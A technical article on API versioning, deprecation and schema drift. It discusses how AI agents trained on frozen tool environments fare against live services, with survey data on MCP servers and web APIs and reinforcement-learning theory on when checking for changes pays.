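# API Versioning, Deprecation and Schema Drift: Agents Trained on Fixed Tools and Used on Live Services

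## What an API version is, and why training environments freeze one

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another to do something, such as look up an order or refund a payment. Each operation it offers is called an endpoint. For most of the history of web APIs, people wrote the calling programs by hand from the provider's documentation. When a provider changed an endpoint, a programmer read the notice and edited the code. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. Unlike those programs, it writes each call anew, using the tool's description and whatever it learned in training.

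Developers mostly train and test tool-using agents in synthetic tool environments, which are simulated services that come with tasks and a grader, the program that decides whether an attempt earns reward. A tool in such an environment usually keeps one name, one set of parameters and one meaning, but live services rename fields, retire endpoints and change what values mean. The general term for this is schema drift, though some papers call it "interface drift" or "tool variability". How much schema drift hurts an agent depends on what changed and what the agent could see of the change.

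### One call to one tool

Take an invented shop with a refund endpoint that has two fields, `order_id` and `amount`. A schema is the machine-readable description of a tool: its name, parameters, types and allowed values. For the refund tool it could look like this:

```
{ "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer's order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
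      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number",
                  "description": "Amount in dollars" } },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"] } }
```

The software around the model, which engineers call the host, puts this text into the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes. Suppose a customer asks for 25 dollars back on order A-1042. The model writes the tool's name and two arguments, "A-1042" and 25. The host sends this call to the service, which pays the refund and returns a result. The host then adds the result to the context so that the model can continue.

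The model does not call the service directly. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that the model writes a call based on one description of the tool, and the host then selects the software that will execute it. A pause for human approval, a retry or a software update can happen between these two steps.

Two training methods teach a model to do this. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example runs with good tool calls and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores each one, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. An RL grader for the refund task might search the simulated shop's database for a 25-dollar refund on order A-1042 and give a reward of 1 if it finds one. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues,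 2024) describes the typical recipe as SFT on a large amount of tool-use data, with a tool manual or worked examples in the prompt when the model is used. Both the training data and the prompt material show the tools as they were at the time of recording or writing.

### How providers version an API

An API version is a provider's commitment to keep the same fields and meanings for callers that request that version. The commitment rules out only changes that would break existing callers. GitHub, the code-hosting company, treats a change as breaking if it adds a required parameter, changes a type, removes an allowed value, or adds a validation rule to an existing parameter. It calls new optional parameters and extra response fields "additive" and adds them to every supported version, so the schema will grow even for a caller that stays on one version.

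*How Are Web APIs Versioned in Practice?*, a study of 603,293 API descriptions from 2015 to 2023, found more than fifty formats for version labels. In semantic versioning, the label has three numbers, as in 2.4.1. The first number goes up with a backward-incompatible change, the second with new but compatible functions, and the third with compatible bug fixes (Serbout and Pautasso, 2023, *An Empirical Study of Web API Versioning Practices*). Other providers use the release date as the label.

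The caller also needs a way to request a version. Many providers put it in the address, so that `/v1/refunds` and `/v2/refunds` exist side by side. *API Versioning Best Practices* (2026), by the API directory publicapis.dev, counted 225 public APIs with readable descriptions. Of these, 140 put the version in the address and 84 declared none. The directory's listings are not a random sample, but they show that many services give callers no version to rely on.

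GitHub instead has clients name the version in a header, a labelled line of metadata sent with a web request. *REST API version 2026-03-10 is now available* (GitHub, 2026) announced the company's first dated version with breaking changes. Requests that name no version still get the one from November 2022, which GitHub will support for at least 24 more months. GitHub answers requests for versions it no longer supports with "410 Gone".

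Stripe, the payments company, ties the version to the customer. According to a post from inside the company, *Why Doesn't Stripe Automatically Upgrade API Versions?*, an account's first request fixes its version to the one current that day. Stripe's *Versioning* documentation describes two ways to override this. A developer can set a `Stripe-Version` header on a single request, or use one of Stripe's own client libraries, whose recent releases each use the version that was current when they came out. WalletConnect similarly pins merchants' accounts to a dated version. Two agents can therefore send identical requests and get different behaviour because their owners signed up in different years, and the schema the model reads need not mention this.

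Good versioning delays drift but doesn't prevent it. An API change still reaches the agent when the provider ends support for the old version, or when someone upgrades the account or the library and forgets to update the tool description. If the provider doesn't version its API, changes reach the agent immediately.

### How providers give notice

Deprecation is a provider's notice that callers should stop using an endpoint or field and that it may be removed. Retirement is the removal itself. Two published specifications, only one of which is on the internet's formal standards track, define headers for giving such notice in machine-readable form.

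*RFC 9745* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) defines the Deprecation header, which gives the date on which a resource becomes or became deprecated as a Unix timestamp. For example, `Deprecation: @1688169599` means the end of June 30, 2023. Deprecation does not change how the resource behaves. The Sunset header, defined in *RFC 8594* (Wilde, 2019), gives the date after which the resource will probably stop responding. If a provider sends both headers, the sunset date must not come before the deprecation date. After the sunset date, a request may return "410 Gone", "404 Not Found" or a redirect, or it may get no response. Both dates are hints that the provider may revise, and a client that does not interpret the headers finds out only once the resource is gone.

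Few providers seem to use these headers. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues APIs, found six listed providers that declare the Sunset header, though others may send it without declaring it. When a provider does send the header, it goes to the host or a program behind it, and reaches the model only if a developer has written code to copy it into the context.

### What the Model Context Protocol versions

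The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for servers to list their tools to a model and receive its calls. An MCP server often stands between the agent and an older API. For example, the shop could run an MCP server that calls the refund endpoint. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 28, 2026 revision, gives the current rules. A client, the part of the host that communicates through the protocol, sends a `tools/list` request to get the tool definitions. To use a tool, it sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments. If a server has declared support for change notifications, it should notify subscribed clients when the list changes. The list can also include a lifetime for cached copies, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

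MCP identifies its revisions by date. Every request declares which revision it follows, and a server that does not support that revision returns an error listing the ones it does. Deprecated protocol features stay in the specification for at least twelve months, or ninety days under an exception for urgent cases. These rules cover only the form of the messages. A tool definition has a name, a description and an input schema, and may also have a title, icons, an output schema and annotations about behaviour. It has no standard field for the tool's version, deprecation or end date.

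The official registry of MCP servers versions whole servers rather than single tools. Each publication of a server must carry a unique version string that nobody can alter afterwards, and the registry recommends semantic versioning. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, examined all 20,359 servers in the registry. Nearly 97 percent of the version strings followed the semantic format. Only about 1.5 percent of servers had ever used the registry's deprecation status, which applies to a whole server and has no field for a date. Server authors largely follow the available guidance, but there is none for single tools.

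Lane also raises a problem that rarely came up in older versioning practice. A model reads a tool's description when it decides whether and how to call the tool, so rewording the description can change the behaviour of every agent that uses it. A program that compares the structure of the two schemas will find no difference. Of the 61,097 tools that Lane catalogued, 58,937 had a description.

### Why environment builders freeze a schema

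The best argument for freezing the tools in a training environment is the later history of ToolBench, a large test of tool use that Qin and colleagues published in 2023. ToolBench gave models access to thousands of real APIs on the web. This came close to training agents on live services, which a builder might be expected to do because live tools change.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, reran four combinations of model and search method with ToolBench's original settings, months after its release. All four scored below the published figures. The team then had a language model write calls to the APIs in the collection, and 44.4 percent of the calls succeeded. Some of the others failed for lack of authorisation or because of errors in how ToolBench had processed the documentation, so the failure rate does not measure drift alone. To test the effect of dead tools, the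 team made 10, 20 and then 50 percent of the working tools return failures, and scores fell considerably.

ToolBench's grader was also unstable. The grader, a language model, judged whether each task was solvable and whether the answer solved it, and a task judged unsolvable counted as a pass. Over six runs on the same 200 tasks, the grader accepted between 16 and 22 answers as solved, but the reported pass rate ranged from 31.5 to 55 percent, largely because its judgments of which tasks were solvable changed between runs. A difference between two models' pass rates could therefore come from the grader rather than the models.

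StableToolBench replaces the live services with a virtual server that works in a fixed order:

1. It looks for the exact call, endpoint and arguments together, in a store of about 165,000 saved responses.
2. If the call is not there, it tries the real API.
3. If the real API fails, a language model invents a plausible response from ToolBench's original documentation and up to five saved examples.

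The server then saves the new response for next time. Guo and colleagues also froze the task list at the 765 of 1,100 tasks that a panel of three models judged solvable, and switched to a stronger judge. With half of the working tools disabled, scores stayed within the ordinary variation between runs. These repeatable scores could still be wrong, since the new judge correctly assessed 74 percent of the answers in a sample that people had labelled.

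The design also hides drift, because a retired endpoint keeps returning responses in the format of the old documentation, from either the store or the simulator. This helps when comparing models, and others have adopted the design for that reason. *CodeTool* (2025) used StableToolBench because so many of the original tools had become inaccessible, and *ParaTool* (2026) cites endpoints going offline, usage quotas and drifting response formats.

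Training adds more reasons to freeze the API version. An RL run can need many thousands of attempts, and no shop will pay a real refund for each one, whereas saved responses are quick and cheap. The grader also has to match the schema. If the simulated shop began to read `amount` in cents while the grader still checked for the number 25, the grader would reward an agent that refunded 25 cents instead of $25 and penalize one that correctly sent 2,500. A builder who varies the schema therefore has to change the grader to match for every task, and freezing both avoids that work.

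### Four changes to the refund endpoint

An agent trained in the frozen shop now goes to work at the real one, where the provider makes one of four changes.

| Change | What the agent sees if somebody updates the description | What happens to a call in the old form |
|---|---|---|
| `amount` becomes `refund_amount` | The new field name | Usually an error: a required field is missing |
| The endpoint moves to a new address | The new address, or a new tool name | "Not found", unless a redirect carries the call over |
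| `amount` is now in cents | "Amount in cents" | Success, and the customer gets 25 cents |
| The provider retires the endpoint and offers no replacement | No refund tool in the list | An error, and no corrected call exists |

The middle column depends on whether the change is announced, which here means that somebody has updated the tool description the agent sees. A company can publish a changelog and send Deprecation headers for a year, but the change is still unannounced to an agent if nobody has edited its tool description. Chen and colleagues write P_c for the collected APIs in the prompt and P_s for the APIs on the server, and they study what a model does when the two differ.

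The last column shows whether a change is loud or silent. A change is loud if an outdated call returns an error, and silent if the call succeeds but does or means something different. Either kind can be announced or not. For example, the switch to cents is silent even if the shop announces it. If the model overlooks the new wording and sends 25 as before, the service accepts the call and pays 25 cents.

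Whether a change causes a visible error depends as much on how strictly the service checks its input as on the change itself. In the schema above, `amount` is required, so a call with the old field name fails. If the shop had made the field optional, with a full refund as the default, and ignored unrecognised field names, the same call would have refunded the whole order without returning an error. Kim and Kang found a real case of this sort in GitHub MCP Server, which lets agents operate GitHub. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both accept a request to create a code repository that gives only a name, but version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private.

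Errors also differ in how helpful they are. Chen and colleagues separate invocation errors, where the name or the parameters are wrong, from deprecation errors, where the message includes a notice that the API has gone and a recommendation for a newer one. A model can act on that recommendation. After the fourth change to the refund endpoint, there is no replacement to recommend, and the model should stop and tell the user. Under MCP, the model may never see the error message. Clients should pass on errors about a tool's input, such as a missing field, but they can choose whether to pass on the "unknown tool" error that a renamed tool produces.

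### Where an outdated assumption sits

When an agent sends 25 and means dollars, its mistaken belief about the unit may come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that has seen one form of a call very often may produce it even when the context lists another. *MCP Tool Deprecation* (2026), a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, describes an agent whose tool list contained only `lookup_contact` but which still occasionally called the tool by its former name, `get_user_email`. This happened especially in long sessions or after an error. The post is an anecdote and gives no rate, but it shows that updating the list may not be enough to prevent calls to the old name.

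The old unit may also be in the prompt. The host may be reusing a tool list it fetched last week, or the developer may have written "refund amounts are in dollars" into the standing instructions. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a design document from the operator of an MCP server, treats these as separate problems. Reconnecting fetches a new tool list but doesn't change the instructions a long-lived agent was given when it was created, so the operator proposes a separate mechanism for those.

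Finally, there is stored memory, which includes notes, saved plans and scripts that an agent keeps from one task to the next. A note from March that the API treated a refund of 25 as 25 dollars was correct then but may no longer be. Memory can also help an agent adapt to such changes. In Chen and colleagues' method, a model that has worked out how a changed tool behaves writes a new description of it into its own prompt and uses that description in later calls.

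Outdated weights need more training, an outdated schema needs a fresh tool list, and a wrong note needs correcting. Each fault also needs a different test. If a model starts a new session with an accurate schema and no notes, and still sends dollars, the fault is most likely in the weights, though the model may have read the schema carelessly. If the schema is out of date, even a model that follows instructions perfectly will underpay the customer, so its failure is poor evidence about how it was trained.

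## Records of how live services change

The damage from an outdated tool description depends on how often services change and what they change. Researchers have measured these changes by calling live servers every week, comparing successive versions of published API descriptions, and reading providers' changelogs.

### MCP servers

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran two studies of MCP servers and built a benchmark from the results. In one, they searched Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers, and found 1,869 that clients could reach over the network. They tested every server weekly for three months. The share that were available fell from 72.7 percent in week 1 to 52.0 percent in week 12.

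The share of remote servers that were unavailable rose from 27.3 percent in week 1 to 48.0 percent at the end, and many of those unavailable at the end had also not worked in week 1. This is a rise of 20.7 percentage points, but the paper's introduction gives it as 20.7 percent of remote servers being unavailable. The net loss was about 28 percent of the number that worked in week 1.

It is unclear how much of this loss comes from schema drift. The main errors were "bad request" (18.9 percent) and "internal server error" (16.7 percent). Liu and colleagues attribute both to deployments that broke when servers changed and parts became incompatible. This is plausible, but an abandoned project or an expired key could produce the same errors. In each case, the agent's call returns an error, and no change to the call will make it work until somebody repairs the server.

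The other study looked at servers that users download and run themselves. Liu and colleagues collected server names from Smithery, GitHub and ModelScope, a Chinese platform for AI models, and looked them up on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. They downloaded 1,461 packages with their version histories and dropped those they could not run. That left 515 servers with 9,273 versions, or about 18 each.

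They then checked what had happened to the tools in each server's first version. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of these tools and deprecated 22.1 percent, where "deprecated" seems to mean removed. The introduction adds the two figures and describes all 54.6 percent as deleted or replaced. This overstates the result, since a modified tool still exists and may only have a reworded description. The percentages cover each package's whole history, however long, so they cannot be converted to a yearly rate.

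Liu and colleagues sorted the changes into 18 types. The same six types were the most common in both the npm packages and the Smithery servers. The table lists these six in the paper's order, and the right-hand column gives the expected effect of each on a call in the old form.

| Type of change | Effect on a call in the old form |
|---|---|
| Tool description reworded | Still valid, though the agent may now pick the tool in different situations |
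| New tool added | Still valid, but the agent has more tools to choose from |
| Parameter description reworded | Accepted, and silently wrong if the parameter's meaning changed too |
| Optional parameter added | Accepted, and silently different if the default departs from the old behaviour |
| Tool replaced with a new implementation | An error if the name or required fields changed, otherwise possibly silent |
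| Tool description reworded and optional parameter added | Accepted, with the same risk from a new default |

Most of these changes would not cause an error. Changes that reliably would, such as adding a required parameter or removing a tool, are outside the top six. But the categories mix trivial edits with serious ones. If the shop from the earlier example switched its refund amounts from dollars to cents and updated the description, the change would count as a reworded parameter description, just like a corrected typo.

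Package developers mostly reworded tool descriptions and added tools, while operators of hosted servers more often reworded parameter descriptions and added optional parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest that operators avoid larger changes to keep the service running for existing users. If so, hosted servers may produce fewer failures that raise errors, but they still carry a risk of failures that don't. Users of hosted servers also have less protection, because the server can change for everyone at once, while someone who runs a package can stay on an old version.

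All 18 types are differences between two published interfaces, so if a developer changes what a tool does but not its description or parameters, this method records no change.

### How evenly change is spread

In the official MCP registry, a small share of servers accounts for most of the changes. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 snapshots of the registry from April 30 to July 28, 2026. The median rate of change was about 1.47 percent of entries per day. If every entry were equally likely to change each day, the share that changed at least once in 30 days would be

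1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 35.8 percent.

The measured share was 11.9 percent because the same servers kept changing. The most active 5 percent of servers produced 61 percent of all changes. Among servers that appeared in enough snapshots to judge, three-quarters never changed. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular agent will meet a change. An agent may use its tools for months without meeting one, or it may depend on a server that changes every few days.

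Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found what looks like a much higher rate in the same registry. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, packages or network address. The two results are compatible because Kraishan's figure leaves out the nearly 13,000 servers with only one published version and covers up to eleven months rather than three.

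Kraishan also reports that 40.6 percent of the 8,900 servers changed "silently", but here the word means that a server kept its name and other identifiers while its description or address changed, which differs from the sense explained earlier. Most of these cases are rewritten descriptions, so the figure does not measure how often a call succeeds and does the wrong thing. More worryingly, 370 servers moved their network address to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but a client cannot tell a migration from a takeover.

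Neither study measured how tool schemas changed over time, because the registry does not store them. A server can therefore rename every field of every tool without changing its registry entry. The "description" that Bharti tracked is a summary of the whole server in at most 100 characters, and the model may never see it.

MCP servers are also very new. The oldest record in Kraishan's data dates from September 2025, and the median server has one star on GitHub, the site's measure of popularity. Many are probably small projects that their authors are still developing. It would be a mistake to apply their failure rates to a payments company's API that customers have built on for years.

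### Older web APIs

Studies of ordinary web APIs cover a longer period. They mostly use OpenAPI files, which describe a web API in a standard format that programs can read. For *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, Serbout and Pautasso (2024) took the histories of such files from public GitHub repositories. They chose 3,075 APIs that used semantic versioning and had released at least one new version. A program compared each version with the next and found 506,273 changes.

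Serbout and Pautasso classified 151,329 of the changes as breaking and 181,916 as non-breaking. They called the other 173,028 undecidable, because their effect depends on how strictly the caller or the service checks messages. For example, a new field in a response breaks only programs that reject unknown fields.

The ratio of breaking to non-breaking changes depends heavily on how undecidable changes are classified. It is 0.43 if they count as non-breaking and 1.78 if they count as breaking. Serbout's later doctoral thesis gives a ratio of 2.44, so any single figure for how often APIs "break" should be treated with caution.

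About 70 percent of the APIs (2,148) made at least one definite breaking change. The paper's figure of 80.87 percent also includes APIs with only undecidable changes. The 70 percent figure still overstates the rate for web APIs in general, because Serbout and Pautasso left out more than 11,000 otherwise similar APIs that had never released a new version.

Version numbers gave callers little warning of breaking changes. Semantic versioning requires a major upgrade for every breaking change, but only 8 percent came in one. Minor upgrades contained 54,443 breaking changes, and patches, which should only fix bugs, contained 63,541. (The paper's text gives 87,471 for minor upgrades, but that is the number of undecidable changes.) Of the 2,148 APIs, 1,970 made at least one breaking change without a major upgrade. Serbout and Pautasso count 517 APIs that always followed the rule, but this seems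 to include 339 that had no definite breaking changes, leaving 178 that had them and always labeled them correctly.

Developers describe their habits differently. In the interviews for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023), all 17 participants said they raise the version number when they introduce a breaking change. Both findings may be accurate, since the participants were describing how they manage APIs at work, while public repositories also hold experiments and personal projects. A developer may also remove an allowed value from a field without thinking of it as a breaking change.

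Few providers seem to keep an old version running for callers who want to avoid these changes. *How Are Web APIs Versioned in Practice?* found that between 4 and 14 percent of APIs had several versions in production, depending on the source of the API descriptions. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the paper identified versions by different labels in the endpoints' addresses, which would miss providers such as Stripe that put the version in a header.

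### Breaking a program and breaking an agent

The most frequent breaking changes in Serbout and Pautasso's data affect what the service sends back. They counted 23,048 cases in which a response field changed its type and 21,210 in which a response field lost one of its allowed values. Changes to requests were less common. For instance, 339 APIs added a required field to a request at some point.

Response changes are a serious problem for conventional programs, which may crash if they expect the number 25 and receive the text "25.00". A language model reads the response as text and will often understand either form, so many changes in the "breaking" column may do an agent no harm. Reworded descriptions, by contrast, matter only to agents. Counts of breaking changes were designed for hand-written clients, so they are only a rough guide to the risk for agents.

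Serbout and Pautasso found that 1,211 APIs, or 39 percent of their sample, had removed at least one path (the part of the address that identifies an endpoint) without first marking it as deprecated. This affected more APIs than any other breaking change.

Yasmin, Tian and Yang (2020), in *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs*, looked more closely at advance notice. They wrote a program that searches OpenAPI files for the "deprecated" flag and for words beginning with "deprecat", and ran it on 2,224 files describing 1,368 APIs from a public directory. In a hand-checked sample, the program found every deprecated operation, and 94 percent of the operations it identified as deprecated actually were.

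The directory held 251 API versions that introduced breaking changes. For 87.3 percent of them, the previous version's description marked no operations as deprecated. This test is lenient, because a provider passes if it deprecated any operation, even if it then broke something else.

Notices were also often incomplete. Of the 219 APIs that had deprecated something, 45 percent named a replacement for every affected operation. Only three warned callers at run time with a special header or error code. The other providers may have sent emails or written blog posts, which Yasmin and colleagues' program could not detect. The data are from October 2019, when the Sunset header was new and the Deprecation header was not yet final, so practice may have improved since.

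### Cases from providers' changelogs

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) audits 11 official changelog items, dated 2022 to 2026, from Stripe and the note-taking service Notion to check whether the artificial changes in its experiments resemble real ones. Six items matched the paper's changes to documentation and parameters. Three were close to its other kind of change, which adds similar tools to the agent's list. The last two were larger restructurings that the experiments did not cover.

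The audit shows that such changes occur at established companies. It can't show how common each kind is, because 11 items are too few and Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't describe how they picked them. They also limited their study to changes that leave a tool's meaning intact, so their experiments include nothing like a switch from dollars to cents.

One of the Stripe items is a retirement. In the API version dated March 31, 2025, Stripe replaced its methods for retrieving an upcoming invoice with one that creates a preview of an invoice. A company's agent might use the old method to tell customers what their next bill will be. Stripe ties the version to the account, so the old method keeps working until somebody upgrades the account. The call should then start to fail, which makes the change loud. If the agent's tool list still shows only the old method, the change is also unannounced,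 and the agent cannot fix the problem by itself because the host has not given it the new tool.

In another change, dated July 30, 2025, Stripe renamed the parameter for custom settlement timing, which determines how soon a business can use the money from a payment. As with the renamed refund field, an agent that sends the old name gets an error if the service rejects it. If the service ignores unknown names instead, the agent gets no error and the timing stays as it was.

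Azure MCP Server, which lets agents manage resources on Microsoft's cloud platform, changed its default for public network access between two beta versions. Version 2.0.0-beta.31 left access on when a call did not specify it. Version 2.0.0-beta.32 added an optional setting for access, which is off unless the caller turns it on. Kim and Kang confirmed the difference with thirty pairs of requests, which they recorded without creating any real resources.

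An agent that receives the new description can see the Azure change, because the description lists the setting and its default. An agent that makes a call in the old form gets no error, but the call creates a resource that outside systems can no longer reach. In both large studies, this change would still count as an added optional parameter, which Serbout and Pautasso classify as non-breaking.

Some changes do not appear in a tool's description. Kim and Kang compared releases 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18 of the reference MCP server for Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Both releases gave the model the same relevant description, but the older one misread an argument as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the same call. DBHub, an MCP server for databases, had a similar fault. Version 0.22.2 let a call alter the database in read-only mode, while version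 0.22.6 returned an error.

Both were fixes. They were unannounced, but an agent that moves to the newer release gets an error when a call should fail. If an operator goes back to the older release, the same call goes through without an error. A tool that compares descriptions would miss the change in either direction. A changelog would include it only if the developers knew what they had changed and wrote it down, so changelogs are likely to underrepresent accidental changes.

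Even a complete list of changes would not show how many agents fail, because that also depends on how many agents use each tool and how they write their calls. One new default on a popular server can affect thousands of users. In the earlier GitHub case, where the default for new repositories went from public to private, Kim and Kang also tested a call that explicitly asked for a private repository. That call meant the same thing in both versions, so the change could affect only agents that left out the visibility setting.

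## What the theory predicts about training on one fixed schema

RL strengthens whatever earned reward in training, so we can predict which habits it favours when every tool keeps one schema. Most of this section derives such predictions, which hold only if their assumptions are true. The measurements come mainly from robots and video games, because roboticists met the problem first by training in simulators that never quite match the real machine.

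### The version as a hidden variable

The standard model of a task in RL is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent takes an action, and that action and the environment's current state determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only observations that depend on the state, so it may need to remember earlier ones to act well.

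*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state includes what the user wants, how each tool actually works and whether each service is healthy. The agent observes the conversation, the tool descriptions and the results of its earlier calls. An action is a tool name with its arguments.

For schema drift, the important part of the hidden state is the service's version, v. For the refund endpoint, let v = 1 mean that `amount` is in dollars and v = 2 that it is in cents. Suppose the environment draws v at random at the start of each task and keeps it until the task ends. This structure is called a latent MDP, and *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses it to analyse training in simulators. A policy chooses the next action from everything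 seen so far, and training searches for the policy with the highest reward averaged over the draws of v.

If the change is unannounced, the agent reads "Amount in dollars" under both versions and can tell them apart only by the service's responses. The model does not cover changes that occur during a task.

### Recalling the schema and reading it earn the same reward

Suppose that v = 1 in every training task. One policy reads the unit in the description and converts the amount to match. Another has learned that `create_refund` takes dollars and writes 25 regardless of the description. Both send 25 in every task, the simulated shop refunds $25, and the grader gives a reward of 1. Their average rewards are identical, so RL doesn't favor either. The same is true of SFT, because both policies produce the recorded call.

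The two policies differ only when the description says "cents", and training contains no such task.

When recalling a fixed schema and reading it work equally well in training, which one the model learns depends on its existing habits and on which is easier to learn. Ten tools that appear in every task are easy to memorise. Thousands of tools that each appear a few times are hard to memorise, so reading is probably easier. Freezing the schema should therefore do more harm in a small environment than in a large and varied one.

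### When a check pays

An agent can also look for evidence that its schema is out of date, for example by fetching the tool list again or looking up an earlier refund. Let p be the probability that the schema has changed, L the loss from acting on the old one, and c the cost of a check that reveals the change. An agent that does not check loses pL on average. An agent that checks pays c and avoids the loss. Checking therefore pays when

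pL > c.

Suppose a check costs 2 cents in computing and delay. If the shop has switched from dollars to cents, a call in the old form underpays the customer by $24.75. With that loss as L, checking is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.02 / 24.75, or about 1 in 1,240. If the shop has instead switched from cents to dollars, the old call sends 2,500 and overpays by $2,475, so checking is worthwhile once p exceeds about 1 in 124,000.

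The probability p grows with the time since the agent last confirmed the unit. Suppose a service like this changes its unit once every ten years on average. An hour after the last check, p is about 1 in 87,600 and the expected loss on one refund is 0.03 cents, so another check would be a waste. After 30 days, p is about 0.8 percent and the expected loss is 20 cents, ten times the cost of checking.

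If the check detects a change only with probability q, the condition becomes pqL > c. If instead the check always detects a change and protects n refunds of the same size, the condition becomes pnL > c, so an agent about to pay a thousand refunds should check at a much lower p than an agent paying one.

In a frozen environment p is zero, so pL is zero however large the loss L would be. Checking then lowers the expected score whenever an extra step reduces reward, whether through step limits, length penalties, discounting (which makes later reward count for less) or the chance of a mistake. If a correct refund earns a reward of 1 and an extra step subtracts 0.02, attempts with a check score 0.98 and attempts without one score 1, so over many updates RL trains the agent to stop checking. If extra steps don't reduce reward, checking and not checking score the same.

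Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they trained a language model in a simulated environment with fixed tools and then tested it with ambiguous results, such as an empty response. The model explored alternatives less the longer it had been trained, under both SFT and RL. This fits the derivation but doesn't confirm its mechanism. The RL reward they describe covers only the answer and its format, so extra steps may not have been penalized, and a habit formed on trouble-free tasks would also explain the decline.

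A policy can also be right almost all the time and still be a bad choice. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* with two possible environments. An action gives a reward of 1 per step in the first and a penalty in the second, while doing nothing gives 0 in both. If the second environment has a probability of 1 percent, always taking the action is the best policy 99 percent of the time, but its average reward is negative once the penalty exceeds 99.

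Their next example shows why checking is hard to learn from experts. It has two equally likely environments and three actions. The first action earns 1 in environment A and −2 in B, the second earns −2 in A and 1 in B, and waiting earns 0 in both. Waiting is not the best action in either environment. But for an agent that has no memory and cannot see which environment it is in, waiting beats the other two actions, which each earn −0.5 on average.

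Checking the API version is like waiting, in that anyone who already knew the version would skip it. Example runs from experts who know their version will contain no checks, so a model that imitates them has none to copy.

### The uncertainty that limited training leaves

So far, the agent has had difficulty because it cannot see some information about its environment. Ghosh and colleagues show that limited training creates the same difficulty even when the agent can see everything it needs.

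In one thought experiment, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map or look through the enclosure windows, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so it stops using the windows. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95 percent of them correctly, it would have done better with the windows.

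An updated tool description states the new unit, but an agent trained on few descriptions may misread an unfamiliar description. The agent can check the amount directly by looking up the refund after paying it.

The formal version starts with a prior, a probability for each environment M that could be the real one. The training evidence D turns this into a posterior, P(M | D), over the environments that remain possible. Each episode of a new POMDP then takes place in one environment drawn from the posterior, and the agent does not observe which one. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty is in the agent's knowledge. They prove that if the prior is correct, a policy's average reward in this POMDP equals its expected reward at test time. The best policy will in general use memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which environment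 it is in.

Suppose a shop's refund call now rejects `amount`, and the agent assigns a 60 percent chance to `refund_amount` as the new name, 30 percent to `amount_cents` and 10 percent to `value`. If it tries them in that order, it makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 failed calls on average. If it repeats its first guess until it reaches a limit of 20 calls, it averages 0.4 × 20 = 8 failed calls. The two policies earn the same reward in a training environment where the first guess is always right.

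Ghosh and colleagues observed this failure when they trained an agent to label pictures of clothing and let it guess again after each mistake. On new pictures, the agent kept repeating the same wrong label. A variant that ruled out failed labels did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

They also tested on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, using 200 levels for training. Their method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises disagreement between them. On new levels, it beat a standard RL method in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. When they cut the maze game to 50 training levels, the standard method's score on new levels fell during training and ended below the untrained, random policy's score.

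The game results came from networks trained from scratch. A language model has already been trained on text about thousands of APIs, so its uncertainty about a new one is smaller, and we can't use the size of the effect in games to estimate its size in tool use. The proof also depends on a correct prior, and nobody knows the true distribution of future API changes.

Adding randomness to an agent's behaviour is not a general fix. Ghosh and colleagues prove that standard ways of doing so can fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy, because the right amount of experimentation depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. An agent that checks a random 5 percent of its refunds would waste most of the checks and miss most of the changes.

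### Domain randomization

If training on one version causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to train on many. Roboticists do this through domain randomization, varying the features of a simulator so that reality falls within the range the model has seen. In an early demonstration, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*) trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. The images had random, unrealistic textures and random lights and camera positions. On photographs of a real table, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in the simulator.

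A block's position does not depend on its colour, so the network only had to learn to ignore colour. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states that if the correct answer does not depend on a feature, varying that feature encourages a network to make predictions that don't depend on it either. Some schema drift changes only features of this kind. For example, the choice of the refund tool should not depend on whether it is called `create_refund` or `refund_create`, although the call has to copy the current name.

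A switch from dollars to cents is different because the correct call depends on it, so the agent has to infer this hidden variable and act on it. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, tested this with a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target. They randomised 95 physical parameters, such as mass and friction, and held most of them fixed within each episode. The policy did not receive their values, so it had to infer them from how the puck and the arm had responded so far.

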